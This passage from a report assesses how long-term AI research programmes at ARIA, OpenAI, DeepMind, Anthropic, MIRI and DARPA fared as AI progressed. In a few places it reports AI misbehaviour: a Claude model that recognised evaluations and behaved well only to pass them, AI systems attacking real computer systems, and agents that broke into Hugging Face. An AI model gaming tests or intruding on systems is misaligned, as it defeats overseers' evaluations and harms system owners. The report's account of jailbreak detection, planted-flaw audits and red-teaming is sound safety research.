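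One of the two reasons is also easier to check than the other. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether general-purpose models do the four jobs well enough. Whether governments would ever have agreed on gatekeepers is a political judgement, and the wide availability of powerful models is only indirect evidence that they would not have.

ARIA responded to faster progress by moving the £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's £59 million, to the strand that builds mathematical tools. These tools help AI agents write software together with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small trusted program then checks the proof. Better AI makes the tools more valuable because it writes better proofs and produces more code that somebody has to check. The new thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take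 people two to 17 weeks.

As hope of consensus faded, ARIA aimed to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where DARPA's older HACMS programme had already shown that formally verified software could withstand determined attacks. This substantially changed the applications strand, which nine teams had been working on since spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA let the teams finish but dropped the follow-up call, in which it would have chosen two to four areas for full products. It said it might extend a few projects that had made exceptional progress.

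By November 2026, ARIA had put £22 million into eight new cybersecurity projects. It has also opened a rolling call with much shorter cycles than before. Teams can apply at any time, ARIA reviews applications every quarter, and the winners work in eight-week sprints while a separate team tries to break what they build. Each award is worth £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The call keeps grants large but shortens how far ahead anyone has to plan in detail.

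The mathematical work continued with little disturbance. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. By August 2026, 15 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists were still active, and the other seven had closed, presumably on schedule. But the cancelled team was due to sign off the software requirements and take over maintenance of the finished code. One of the open questions in the new thesis is who will maintain the code after the programme ends.

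Applicants' losses are harder to establish. ARIA had set aside £1 million in the first phase for up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two people for three and a half months, or at most 35 person-months in total. It had warned applicants that it might choose nobody, and the second phase was also open to teams that had received nothing in the first. ARIA's money could cover a team's time, but it could not make up for the goodwill the team lost by asking outside backers and future staff for commitments that came to nothing.

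ARIA would have lost far more if it had stopped a year later, because by then the winner would have set up a secure non-profit institution and persuaded people to leave other jobs for it. Stopping before the award avoided nearly all of that loss, though it disappointed people who had only written proposals. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to tell from the tools or the cybersecurity projects whether the money is better spent.

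### Scaling Compute and its thousandfold target

Scaling Compute began with the aim of cutting the hardware cost of training large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000, without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories (ARIA, 2024). By October 2024, training the largest models cost more than £100 million. ARIA funded 12 projects at first. Some work on chips that use noise and physical processes, which ordinary computers suppress, and others work on networks or on software that predicts how a new design would perform at full scale.

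ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024) made the target measurable by tying it to three training jobs from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The goals for each job combined cost and time. Within a year, the choice of training jobs looked too narrow.

In February 2025, Suraj Bramhavar, the programme director, explained why. ARIA had concentrated on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, because companies were already investing heavily in inference, or running a finished model. Bramhavar (2025), in *Moving Targets in AI*, admitted that ARIA had failed to predict that repeated inference would be a third valuable form of training, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. Each of the three makes different demands on hardware. OpenAI's new models improved their answers by working through long chains of thought, so computing power used at inference could partly replace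 computing power used in pre-training. Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how large a saving better algorithms could make on existing hardware.

Bramhavar asked the teams whether ARIA should replace the cost target with a hardware specification, such as operations per second per watt. They overwhelmingly wanted to keep cost. They argued that a specification leaves out much of what makes a technology useful, and that cost matters more than any other single measure in deciding whether anyone adopts it, as long as the calculation includes everything. The cost target is more likely to stay relevant, but it is harder to verify because nobody can measure the cost of mass-producing a device that exists only in a laboratory. ARIA has to rely on each team's estimate and ask the team to justify it, whereas it could test a specification on the bench.

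A cost target also depends on what the new hardware has to beat. Suppose, for illustration, that a team builds hardware in three years that is 1,000 times cheaper than the hardware of 2024, and that the cost of ordinary hardware halves every two years. Suppose also that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. The team's advantage over its competitors at the end is:

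advantage = 1,000 / (gain in ordinary hardware × gain from algorithms that the new hardware can't use)

Ordinary hardware improves by a factor of 2.8 over the three years, so the new hardware's advantage is about 350-fold if it can run all the latest algorithms. If it can't run any of them, the advantage falls to about 13-fold, because the algorithms have improved by a factor of 27. Hardware that is 13 times cheaper might still sell very well, but it would not change who can afford to build AI. Bramhavar drew a similar lesson from DeepSeek, that new hardware should either add to the gains from algorithms or make new kinds of algorithm possible.

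ARIA therefore needed to keep track of competing commercial hardware. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025) offered up to £2 million for a team to choose representative AI models and measure what they cost to train, fine-tune and run on the latest commercial hardware. The team would send updates every quarter from May 2025 until September 2027, alternating between reports on which models to test and reports on the tests themselves, so that the choice of models would also stay current.

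The idea for this benchmarking predated the discussion with the teams, although Bramhavar presented it as a result of that discussion. In June 2024 ARIA had offered up to £1 million for similar work, with reports every six months, and had already called its programme goals "moving targets". But that offer covered only training. ARIA had foreseen that costs would fall, but not that a different use of computing would become just as important. The revision doubled the budget and the frequency of reports, and added the uses of computing that the earlier offer had left out.

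The benchmark became public in September 2026. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), an announcement from the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, describes tests that follow AI agents through realistic tasks, including the time they spend waiting for other software. The tests cover established chips from NVIDIA and AMD and newer ones from Tenstorrent and Cerebras, and compare their cost, speed and energy efficiency. The researchers found that the cheapest chip was rarely the fastest. TEAS only measures how chips run models, so ARIA cannot use it alone to judge how close anyone is to the original target for training.

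ARIA has also made a much larger addition to the programme, the Scaling Inference Lab. ARIA's retrospective, *Scaling Compute* (2026), traces the lab to a problem that the benchmarking had raised: a component that looks good on the bench may bring no benefit in a complete system. ARIA is spending £50 million on the lab, about half of the programme total given in *Scaling Compute*, and the government has added £20 million. Every six months, the lab plans to build a rack of equipment containing one unproven technology and compare the rack's performance with that of commercial systems. The first four racks test running models on cheap or older chips, dividing work among different kinds of chip, switching data between machines with light, and computing with light.

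Changing one component at a time makes it much easier to tell whether the new technology caused a gain. A new rack every six months also lets the lab adopt current AI models and commercial hardware, much as TrojAI did with its rounds.

The thousandfold figure has not changed since 2024, but it now refers to a different cost. In the original documents, it was the hardware cost of training large models. In September 2026, ARIA wrote that the programme had set out in 2024 to cut the cost of running large-scale AI. The programme's current goal refers more broadly to the cost of AI hardware. There are good reasons to care more about running models than ARIA did in 2024, but someone who read only the later version would not know that the target had changed. ARIA's retrospective did not report a measured cost reduction for any of the 12 projects, so there is no result yet to compare with either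 version.

### Which parts lasted

| Programme | Kept | Dropped or overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Inspecting finished models, challenge rounds with secret test models | Image classifiers as the main subject, weight analysis on large models |
| Safeguarded AI | Mathematical tools and the contracts to build them | The machine-learning team, the follow-on call for physical applications, the hope of international consensus |
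| Scaling Compute | Cost as the goal, research on unconventional hardware | Pre-training as the main measure of cost |

The parts that lasted mostly became more useful as AI improved. Larger models from unknown sources need more checking, AI agents write more code that needs proofs, and heavier use of AI makes cheaper computing more valuable. The machine-learning team at Safeguarded AI was becoming less useful, since AI companies were about to do much of its work for their own reasons. Nobody else replaced weight analysis, but it failed because it depended on models staying small.

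The evaluation systems in both TrojAI and Scaling Compute did well because they do not depend on which method works best. A set of secret models can test any detector, and a cost comparison can include any chip. But these systems need constant upkeep. NIST had to train new models for every round, and ARIA had to enlarge its benchmarking plan within eight months of first advertising it.

The aims look more durable in the table than they were, because managers can describe an aim broadly enough for it to survive almost anything. When ARIA explained the Safeguarded AI pivot in November 2025, it said its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". Six months later it had given up on the international consensus that the original demonstration was meant to bring about. Scaling Compute kept the number in its aim but applied it to something else. Both changes may have been wise, but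 a funder who wants to know whether a programme met its original aim needs to keep the original wording.

Stopping work was much faster than replacing it. ARIA ended the machine-learning competition after a conversation and a call, but took about six months from the public explanation to publish a new thesis, and up to a year to fund the eight cybersecurity projects. The Scaling Compute benchmark became public 18 months after the call for a team, although the team had to give ARIA and the other researchers private updates in the meantime.

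Delays like these reduce the value of being able to redirect money. In the earlier example of a £10 million programme, being able to move £8 million to other work worth £11 million raised the expected gain by £1.5 million. If that work took a year to find and start, and the delay lowered its value to £9 million, the increase would be only £500,000. A funder could shorten the delay by keeping a list of alternatives that are ready to start. ARIA's rolling call for cybersecurity projects works similarly, because proposals keep arriving whether or not a project has just ended.

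Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who ran the programmes or received money from them. Reese and colleagues are frank in the TrojAI report about what failed, but they include members of the research teams as well as the testers. ARIA has an incentive to present its changes as foresight. The three programmes are also unlikely to be typical, since their managers made large changes and then wrote about them. Programmes that stuck to an outdated plan or quietly closed would leave much less evidence to study.

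We also can't observe what would have happened if ARIA had awarded the £18 million. The team might have spent two years building something anyone could buy by 2027. It might equally have used each new general-purpose model to get further than the companies that made those models. ARIA had this second outcome in mind when it asked applicants how they would use automated AI research to speed up their own research.

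ARIA could still test part of its reasoning. Teams that had drafted applications would have chosen metrics and made the two-year forecasts that the call required. At the end of 2027, ARIA could apply those metrics to the general-purpose models then available. The cancellation would look right if the models matched what the teams had hoped to achieve with £18 million, but if they fell far short, ARIA would have stopped work that nobody else was going to do.

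## Dated research goals at AI laboratories and independent institutes

When ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition, it had to guess what the AI companies would release over the next two years. Researchers at those companies have better information because they use new models before anyone else and know roughly what is coming next. They can also change their goals without amending a grant agreement. If programmes fail mainly because their planners lack information about frontier models, plans made inside the companies should last longer than plans made elsewhere.

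### A four-year goal with a three-month budget

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new research team that had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. A superintelligence would be much smarter than people, so they could not reliably check its work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

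OpenAI's team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use a great deal of computing power to have it do the rest of the work. To get that far, the team needed a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, for instance by having one AI system help assess another. It also needed ways to search the resulting system for bad behaviour. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI set the aim and the date but left the methods open, expecting the team's priorities to "evolve substantially".

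OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be spread over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Although the team had a four-year goal, its computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. They also routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews.

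One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all of it in the last year. Even 20% every year would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company added more, because the promise covered only what it had secured by July 2023. For example, if the company's computing power had doubled every year and the team had received the full 20% of the 2023 amount throughout, the team's share would have fallen to 2.5% after three years.

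In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing power got worse after that, while another said it had been a problem from the start. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into its four-year effort, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

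### Starved, not overtaken

Outside progress does not seem to have made the team's work redundant, since the problem is still unsolved. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (reported in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI has also kept the team's central idea, since it now hopes to build an automated AI researcher that could work on alignment.

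One way to tell whether a programme lacked resources or was overtaken by AI progress is to ask whether more resources would have restored its value. A bigger budget would do little for a team building something anyone can already buy. It would probably have helped Superalignment a lot, because the team had ambitious ideas that it lacked the computing power to test. A funder who attributed the team's problems to the speed of AI progress might mistakenly shorten its grants, when the problem was that the team's support was too easy to withdraw.

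AI progress may have contributed indirectly. As AI products become more valuable, so does the computing power they use, and a team whose results are years away has to compete with those products for computing power every quarter. OpenAI's leaders may also have lost faith in the approach. After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. The leaders' reasons for refusing the team's requests are not public, since OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment and all of Kahn's sources were anonymous.

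A laboratory can reallocate computing power very quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and within a week the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Such a company can change direction far more easily than a consortium of universities, although a university team with a signed grant would probably have kept its budget through a boardroom dispute.

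### Why DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, changed course because of its own results. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and most of the numbers help to represent many ideas at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to approximate each list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers hoped this would separate the ideas, so that each feature matched a concept people recognise.

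Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described several early interpretability results in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one Claude model, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported testing whether the features were useful for detecting when a user wanted something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. They compared detectors built from features with a linear probe, a well-established method that takes a weighted sum of the model's numbers. The probe learns the weights from labelled examples, without any information about what the numbers mean. Smith and colleagues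 expected the probe to pick up superficial patterns and a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks.

Instead, the linear probe did better. On the measure that TrojAI also used, it scored a perfect 1 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit their training examples. Those with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

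The autoencoder features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One feature seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this before the final comparison helped the linear probe win.

The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads it, told Sam Marks of Anthropic that the decision rested on several failed applications and known flaws, not on this test alone. Marks objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result was better evidence about the limits of interpretability than about autoencoders. That is a fair objection, and Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the probe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin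 and colleagues, 2026) later tested autoencoders more directly, using artificial data with known features, and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

DeepMind's researchers could have compared autoencoders with linear probes at the start, without foreseeing AI progress. Nanda, Engels and colleagues admitted as much in the team's later statement of aims, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). For much of 2024, they had measured how accurately autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of features, without knowing how much accuracy was needed for practical use. They thought they would have learned much faster by trying practical tasks.

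In the statement, the team gave up complete reverse-engineering of AI models as its main goal. Researchers now tie each project to a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a longer-term aim. When they explore without such a task, they aim to stop after about two weeks and either find one or move on.

Their leading example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern of internal activity linked to this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

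The new strategy was partly a response to AI progress. Newer models behave in more interesting ways, and most existing techniques struggle with AI agents and long chains of reasoning. But Nanda and colleagues say they would want quick feedback even if human-level AI were 20 years away. A two-week limit could end work that needs years to succeed, and some of the HHMI investigators' projects needed that long. Nanda and colleagues concede that more ambitious goals might be achievable with enough time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop pursuing them.

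### Two institutes that changed direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, began working on alignment around 2003. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why MIRI would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research from then on (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans.

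Faster AI progress was one of Bourgon's reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. However, MIRI's most recent research push, which began in 2017, had "largely failed" by December 2020, according to Nate Soares, another of its leaders. That was almost two years before ChatGPT came out. MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan. Politicians and the public also turned out to be more receptive to warnings about AI than MIRI had expected.

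Nobody else had done MIRI's research for it, but Bourgon saw a danger that powerful AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. The earlier formula for a programme's lead over default arrival doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a result is still useful when it comes. A programme with a hard deadline can be years ahead of everyone else and still finish too late to be of any use. It can try to work faster or to move the deadline. MIRI chose to try to move the deadline through policy work, although Bourgon thought this was very unlikely to succeed and that every other known plan was even less likely to.

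In a dissenting note, one staff member argued that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical work on safety standards could persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Losing that advantage is a drawback of a large pivot, since an organisation that recruited people to do mathematics may not be especially good at policy.

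MIRI has changed its main focus five times since 2000, when its founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Each focus lasted about three to seven years, and most of the changes came before AI was advancing quickly. Research organisations revise their plans for many reasons besides AI progress, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of how often AI progress overtakes those plans.

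The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, planned in April 2025 to close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, argued that huge advances in AI meant the institute had to modernise and concentrate on a few practical problems in defence, the environment and health.

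Innes was also under pressure for other reasons. A review by UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body, had called for changes to the institute's governance and for less domination by universities. Scores of staff had signed a letter in December saying they had lost confidence in the leadership. The cuts came from a single review ten years after the institute was founded, so "almost a quarter" is not a yearly disruption rate, even though it is close to the 0.3 used for illustration earlier. The report also didn't separate projects that AI had overtaken from those that no longer fitted the strategy, and some of the projects the institute handed over may have continued elsewhere.

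### Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability

In the April 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was also willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. He worried that such systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready to diagnose them.

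On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team had substantially changed its priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). He wrote that it had traditionally focused on a long-term effort to understand AI models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

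AI progress was a large part of the reason. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI systems had also seriously misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Interpretability had become more useful as models improved, but the company needed results sooner than the original research plan allowed.

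This change probably brings the team closer to the 2027 goal, because detecting problems does not require a full understanding of the model. It is still hard to say whether Anthropic will meet the goal. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, says that all recent system cards, the safety reports released with new models, now include evidence from interpretability (Anthropic, October 2026). This shows that the methods are in regular use, but not what share of problems they catch. Nobody can work out that share for a released model without knowing all of its problems.

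Planted flaws would make a better test, as they did in TrojAI. In a small trial by Anthropic, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. Marks later acknowledged that searching the model's training data by meaning had also worked well, so the trial was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. Anthropic could repeat the exercise with dozens of flaws and count how many its methods find.

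### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028 (eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

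The best-known figure in the announcement is the 3.1 "agent-workdays" that OpenAI's research organisation used for every day of human work. The figure measures how long the agents ran, although Kahn's 2026 article presents it as three days of research output. A workday is eight hours, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Some of that time may have gone on failed attempts.

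OpenAI also used another AI system to estimate how often agents succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. This matches the experiments described earlier, in which agents did the engineering but chose and revised research directions badly.

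OpenAI appears to have met the goal by its own definition, because "under human direction" allows for a good deal of help. The 2028 goal will be harder to meet, and it also depends on whether OpenAI is willing to continue at full speed. The company paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### Whether the inside view helped

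| Goal | Set | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve superintelligence alignment (OpenAI) | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024, problem unsolved |
| Interpretability that reliably detects most problems (Anthropic) | April 2025 | 2027 | In regular use, detection rate unknown |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
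| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | October 2025 | March 2028 | In progress |
| Internal red-teaming better than a public bug bounty (Anthropic) | February 2026 | January 2027 | Met in October 2026 |
| Prototype of a highly secure research environment (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | May 2026, later September 2026 | Broadly met, without matching physical security |

Anthropic built an automated system for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It compared the automated system with outsiders who had competed for rewards by trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The automated system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, whereas the reward competitions had taken weeks or months.

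The laboratories have done well on goals set less than a year ahead. Short-term goals are easier to forecast, but both clear successes also involved handing research work to AI, so they became easier as AI improved. The alignment and interpretability goals become harder, because each new model is harder to control or understand. Knowing about that model a few months early helps the researchers only a little.

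Being close to the frontier did not make long plans last. Superalignment ended after ten months, and DeepMind's main work on sparse autoencoders lasted little more than a year. Anthropic's attempt to understand models fully stayed at the centre of its interpretability work for about four years, but MIRI kept to some of its plans for as long with no inside access. These are only a few cases, and the organisations chose very different problems. Insiders may also revise their plans more often because they get bad news sooner and can act on it with little effort, in which case a short-lived plan is not necessarily a bad one.

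As with the three public programmes, most of this evidence comes from the organisations themselves. Their accounts are fairly reliable on what they decided and when. Their explanations of why deserve more trust when they admit something embarrassing, as when DeepMind's researchers wrote that they had spent much of a year measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's announcement that it had met its own goal on time needs more checking. The company's own statements about Superalignment disclosed only a promise and a reorganisation, and the public learned about the missing computing power only because former and current insiders talked to a journalist.

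Anthropic has made its roadmap easier to check by keeping the original wording and target dates of goals it has completed or changed (Anthropic's *Previous goals*). Readers can see, for example, that it moved the deadline for the secure environment because it had put the staff on more urgent security work, and that it retired its main alignment goal in October after testing its safety arguments less than it had intended. The current roadmap has no goal for interpretability, so anyone judging the 2027 aim will have to decide what Amodei meant by "reliably" and "most".

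## Older long programmes that lasted or were overtaken

It is too early to say whether Anthropic will meet its interpretability goal or whether ARIA's new cybersecurity projects will succeed. Older programmes are easier to judge because we know how the rest of their fields developed. Two well-known examples of patient research are a Canadian programme on neural networks and an American one on software that attackers can't break into. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and DARPA's Machine Common Sense were planned just as carefully, but outside progress overtook large parts of both.

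### Neural networks out of fashion

In 2004 most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. But that year the Canadian research organisation CIFAR agreed to fund a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed it with Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others (CIFAR, 2024). Hinton directed it until 2013, according to CIFAR's short biography, *geoffrey hinton*, and it continues today as Learning in Machines & Brains.

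Success came only in 2012, when a network built by Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought Hinton's start-up the next year. A five-year grant signed in 2004 would have run out three years before the contest. The researchers also changed their methods. In 2006 Hinton's group was training networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data, but the winning network in 2012 was trained without that step. CIFAR had backed a group of people and a broad question, which left room for such changes.

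Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, needed fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled photographs as much as it needed the programme's research. Companies had developed the chips for video games, and CIFAR paid for neither the chips nor the photographs. Brain Canada's *creating computers that work like the human brain* is therefore generous in crediting the programme with pioneering deep learning. Neural networks would probably have revived without the programme, though nobody knows how much later. CIFAR may have helped mainly by keeping a small community of researchers in touch and in the field until conditions improved.

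### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme relied on formal verification, which means writing down exactly what a program must do and proving mathematically that it does so. Researchers had hoped for decades that this would produce software without exploitable bugs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains why DARPA thought this goal had become realistic.

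One reason was better solvers, the programs that carry out the logical searches proofs involve. In one experiment, researchers ran the winning solvers from the competitions of 2002 to 2011 on the same computer. The time needed to solve 80 problems fell from about 1,000 seconds with the best solver of 2002 to 40 seconds with the best of 2011, so better algorithms alone had doubled the speed about every two years. DARPA could also point to two finished examples, the seL4 microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) and CompCert, a compiler that turns source code into machine code. HACMS therefore succeeded partly because of good timing, since a programme with the same aim in 1990 would have had to build much of this first.

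HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the researchers had to submit working vehicles for testing by a "red team" of professional attackers. The vehicles included a small quadcopter with open-source software and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. The attackers had all the source code and design documents, but no physical access to the vehicles.

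Before any improvements, the red team spent six weeks on the vehicles and found serious weaknesses in every one. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a restricted language that rules out many common errors. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, meaning it could not read or write memory it was not supposed to access. They also proved that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team had another six weeks to break in and failed. The rebuilt quadcopter had lost some functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation between waypoints.

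The second test was harder. The quadcopter now had an extra computer on which seL4 kept the verified software that communicated with the ground separate from ordinary, unverified Linux running a camera application. DARPA gave the attackers full control of the Linux side. They destroyed the camera application mid-flight but could not disturb the quadcopter's flying. The helicopter, which had a similar arrangement, also withstood the attacks. Its flight tests took place 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

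By the end of the third phase, the helicopter could also withstand malicious software loaded by a maintenance worker or preinstalled on a camera. In both cases, a verified "geofence" kept the aircraft inside its permitted area.

Someone might still be able to break in, even though nobody did in six weeks, and the proofs did not cover radio jamming or faulty hardware. The published account also comes partly from DARPA itself. Still, skilled outsiders with the source code are better judges than a research team assessing its own work. DARPA held the teams to a demanding test on a fixed schedule but gave them a good deal of freedom in how to pass it.

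### Twenty person-years and 123 libraries

The seL4 team estimated that it spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine improving its own tools. The commonly quoted figure of 20 person-years for the verification includes both the proof and the tools.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. The project turned each test into a formal statement that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash, which Claude then had to prove. Claude also found hundreds of bugs the original tests had missed and prepared fixes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает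 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

| | seL4 | Library proofs of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the proofs | People, in about 20 person-years including tools | Claude |
| Software covered | One kernel of about 10,000 lines | 239 test programs built from 123 libraries |
| Property proved | The kernel does what its specification requires and keeps programs apart | The test programs don't crash or misuse memory on inputs up to 64 MB |
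| Length of proof | About 480,000 lines | About 180 million lines |

These achievements differ because a library that quietly returned the wrong answer could pass the 2026 test, but a kernel that did so would fail seL4's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) also points out that the guarantees apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover multithreaded programs or the misbehaviour of real hardware.

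AI has since proved properties closer in kind to seL4's. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 10 November 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which protects old messages if somebody later steals the keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. However, the result depends on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, and a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

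AI can take over this work because nobody needs to trust the writer of a proof. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), the small program that checks proofs is verified and rejects invalid ones, so it doesn't matter how many mistakes an AI model makes on the way. Xavier Leroy verified CompCert in the same proof assistant that the library proofs use, now called Rocq. The trusted checker has therefore lasted, along with the method of stating a property precisely and proving it. So has HACMS's demonstration that verified software can survive a determined attack.

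Proofs now depend much less on scarce human labour. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at Galois, a company that created some of the programming languages for HACMS, was surprised that Claude Code could finish many complex proof steps, though the researcher still had to act as its "project manager". A later Galois article, *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification. Galois sells verification and so has a reason to be enthusiastic, but the library and Signal proofs support its claim.

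Faster proofs don't speed up the rest of a project. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual work in translating between two proof languages, which is a different task from verifying a kernel. If the same factor had applied to the 11 person-years of proving seL4, the total of 22 would only have halved, because the design and tools would still have taken 11. A team starting today inherits much better tools, which are one result of the earlier work.

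Some of the advice from HACMS is now out of date. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because writing a program and its proof together was easier, but the 2026 libraries all existed before Claude started work on them. Fisher and colleagues also listed an accurate model of x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, as a remaining challenge. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that experts produced with the help of frontier models, covering a complete Linux program on x86.

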